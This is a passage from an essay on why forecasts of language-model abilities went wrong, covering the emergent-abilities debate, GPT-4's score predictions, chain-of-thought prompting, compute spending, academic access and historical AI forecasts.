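Even the GPT-3 team, which had bet on scaling, took a flat score on the test of word meanings as a sign that scaling wouldn't help. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected its design, in which the model sees only the words before the one it is predicting, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM used the same design as GPT-3 and did better than chance once it was large enough.

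Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They modeled this with the arithmetic of the ten-step problem, using tokens in place of steps.

They tested this on GPT-3 with multiplication and addition problems. Performance improved gradually with model size when they counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. A model that gets one question in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred, so they also gave the models more questions. They found small models that had seemed unable to do the problems were doing better than chance.

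Broader evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules: an exact match with the correct answer, and full credit for a multiple-choice question if the model gave the right option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, for example by counting a set of pictures as correct only if the network classified every one correctly.

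Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were no better than guessing. But they replied that this improvement doesn't predict the model size at which the score will start to rise. That is the stronger part of their reply, because users usually care whether the whole answer is right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so exact matching measures something real even if it makes progress look abrupt.

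Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI than in the paper. He told the institute that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that this doesn't rule out real ones. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

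Later research has complicated both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave exam questions to models saved at different stages of training. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The same thing happened when they measured the probability the models assigned to the right answer, which should have risen gradually if scoring were the whole explanation.

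*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found another obstacle to predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives the same two options 4% and 5%. It gives the right option more probability than the small model did, but it now chooses the wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

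They measured the effect in five families of models. For about 90% of the questions in a school science set, the probability a model assigned to the right answer rose reliably with computing power. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, that share fell to about 40%. The Brier score, a gradual measure of the kind the 2023 paper had recommended, didn't restore predictability.

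The dispute is still open. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several gradual measures of a small model's output, such as word length, and treats them as a real internal reorganisation. But these changes occurred while one model was training, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when engineers build a larger one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, asks whether an ability that grows steadily under a finer measure should count as emergent at all. For forecasting, whether an ability is called emergent matters less than whether anyone can predict when a useful score will rise.

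### Predicting GPT-4's scores

OpenAI had some success at this. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, its researchers predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises of which GPT-3 had solved none. They used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, in roughly these steps:

1. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.
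2. For each group, they averaged the logarithm of the success rate. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so early progress is visible.
3. They fitted a power law to the results, extended it to GPT-4's computing power, and recorded the predictions before training ended.

Most of the predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems is a more serious limitation, because a jump would be most surprising on problems that small models almost never solve. OpenAI explained that very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The report also plots the results for only one of the six groups.

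OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, so anyone extrapolating would have predicted further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Averages across many tests seem easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found clearer trends in the combined results of dozens of tests than in individual ones.

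Progress in chess had been easier to forecast. In *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues consider most past AI forecasts not very effective, but they make an exception for one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The programs and the champion were rated on the same scale, and the programs' ratings rose fairly steadily. Language researchers also had a smooth measure, the loss, but no particular value of it corresponded to being able to translate or write a working program. Researchers were still looking for ways to connect the loss to such abilities in 2025, as the title of *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) indicates.

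Small error rates compound over many steps, which also explains why people sometimes expect too much. A robot that makes each movement correctly 99% of the time will finish a job of 200 movements only 13% of the time. Someone who sees the individual movements could easily conclude that folding laundry is nearly solved. This may be why the 2016 forecast for laundry was too early, although nobody asked the respondents how they arrived at it.

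### Abilities that people found later

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose the question is "A baker has 5 trays of 12 rolls and sells 37. How many are left?" In ordinary few-shot prompting, the examples in the prompt contain only questions and answers, so the model has to produce "23" at once. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also show the working. The model then writes that 5 trays of 12 make 60 rolls, and that 60 minus 37 is 23. Each step it writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the 60 when it does the subtraction.

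Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, twenty months after the GPT-3 paper. It raised PaLM's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% without changing the model's parameters. That May, another team found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a later version of GPT-3 on the same problems from 10% to 41%.

Tests on small models could not have revealed the benefit of having a model write out its steps, because according to Wei and colleagues, the method beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Forecasters who predicted MATH scores in August 2021 had no published record of the method, which Minerva relied on when it broke the MATH record the following June.

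Ganguli and colleagues gave a more disturbing example of an ability that people discover by asking for it. They had language models predict whether defendants in Florida would commit another crime, a use they opposed. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program designed for this purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, while the ratio for COMPAS was 1.9. Nobody had trained the model for this task, and the researchers thought large models probably had many other undiscovered skills.

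Late discoveries explain only underestimates, since a new way of prompting can reveal abilities but can't remove them. They also make a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a bad answer may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. But if a model needs a prompt that no user would think of, most users still can't use the ability.

### Spending on computing power

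OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Better chips alone can't explain that growth. If computers had doubled in speed every two years and budgets had stayed the same, six years would have brought an eightfold increase. Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Ganguli and colleagues recall that in 2012 a graduate student trained the network that won the ImageNet contest on a single desktop computer, for a few thousand dollars. Training GPT-3 cost several million dollars.

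They argue that scaling laws encouraged this spending. A company that can calculate how far the loss will fall takes less risk than one that funds ordinary research, even if it doesn't know exactly which products will work. Companies therefore built larger models without being able to predict which particular abilities those models would have.

But few forecasters wrote down their assumptions, so there is little direct evidence that they assumed smaller budgets. Gwern did not expect an arms race after GPT-3, and Rodney Brooks underestimated how much companies would pay. Metaculus forecasters, on the other hand, expected computing power to grow faster than it did, though some of the questions they answered were about scientific supercomputers.

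Assumptions about spending can also lead to overestimates. OpenAI had calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Someone who extended this trend from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, would have expected a run several hundred times larger by May 2020. GPT-3 used only about twice as much computing power as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Even after overestimating the computing power, this person could still have underestimated GPT-3's abilities.

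### What academics could and couldn't see

Most academics couldn't train models of this size, and by early 2022 the largest ones they could download for free had 6 to 20 billion parameters. Based on Wei and colleagues' thresholds, a researcher with an 11-billion-parameter model would probably have seen poor arithmetic, near-random scores on MMLU and no benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. These accurate observations would have suggested that the approach wasn't working.

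Academics could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API and had no access to some other well-known models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and ran their arithmetic experiments on OpenAI's models instead.

Universities and governments could have paid to train large models earlier if they had thought it worthwhile. Ganguli and colleagues note that the Large Hadron Collider cost 5 billion dollars to build, roughly a thousand times as much as training GPT-3. In 2022 an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters. Universities and governments lacked large models partly because they expected little from them, and that lack in turn kept expectations low.

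The separation between industry and academia explains why many academics were surprised later than people at OpenAI, but it explains much less about why the jumps were surprising at all. Hestness and Kaplan had published their scaling results openly, and Brown's team misjudged the test of word meanings despite having the largest model in the world. The separation might also cause overestimates, if outsiders see a company's best demonstrations but not its failures. The surveys and contests are a poor test of this because hardly any of them compare insiders with outsiders on the same questions.

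### Caution after failed predictions

AI researchers had good reason to distrust bold forecasts, because earlier ones had been wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed such predictions for Open Philanthropy, nevertheless found that people often exaggerate the early hype. He points out that Simon also expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. People can have a comparative advantage in whatever machines do *relatively* less well, even if machines can do everything. Simon was still wrong about what machines would be able to do, but he wasn't predicting that they would do every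 job better and more cheaply.

Another famous quotation may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky immediately denied saying this. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months.

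Other scientists of the period were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs told Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that they hadn't persuaded him. Pierce later chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the American government to cancel its funding for machine translation. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

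Commercial interest revived AI in the 1980s, when companies built programs that applied rules taken from human experts. In 1984 senior researchers warned at a conference that exaggerated expectations could bring on an "AI winter", and by the end of the decade the market for these systems had collapsed. Muehlhauser concludes that researchers remembered the failures. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

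This caution was probably not the main reason for later errors, because it would have made forecasts too late in general. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected about the right number of achievements, but were too late on language and too early on games. People who remembered the collapses should also have given later dates than their younger colleagues, but seniority made no clear difference. Caution may have discouraged researchers from talking about general AI in public, but that wouldn't necessarily have made them bad at predicting particular results.

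Not everyone had learned to be cautious. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton then said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, which is a small part of the job. He had been too optimistic about AI in radiology, but in 2023 he judged that he had been too pessimistic about AI as a whole, so a general tendency towards caution or enthusiasm can't explain both mistakes.

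### Hindsight and selection

If 100 people each make an independent prediction with a 5% chance of success, about five will be right, and the chance that nobody is right is less than 1%. Historians will remember those five. Russell and Norvig used a sensible method for their chess forecast, but it is famous partly because the year was exactly right.

The surviving records are also a poor sample. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in his collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who compiled the collection worked with the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and the futurists and the interviews were easy for them to find. Most early AI papers contained no forecast of how quickly the field would progress, and Muehlhauser suspects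 that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. The early record may therefore make the whole field look more optimistic than it was.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a harsh critique of AI. Muehlhauser thinks it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but he admits that he can never know how he would have reacted to it without knowing what happened in the next fifty years.

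Selection also affects which jumps people try to explain. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tests, about 40 ways of scoring them and results for about 10 families of models, which makes some 88,000 combinations. (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million, but their figures don't multiply to that.) Some of these would show a sudden rise by chance, and researchers who look for surprising graphs will find them. People rarely ask why nobody predicted GPT-3's average over many tests, which rose much more smoothly than its score in addition.

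Hindsight and selection can make forecasters look better or worse than they were, but they can't cause errors in forecasts already written down. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, says that ChatGPT seemed to have abilities that some people had thought were a decade away or impossible. This is only a recollection, but the 2022 survey supports it, and so do the contest forecasts for MATH, which were much too low.
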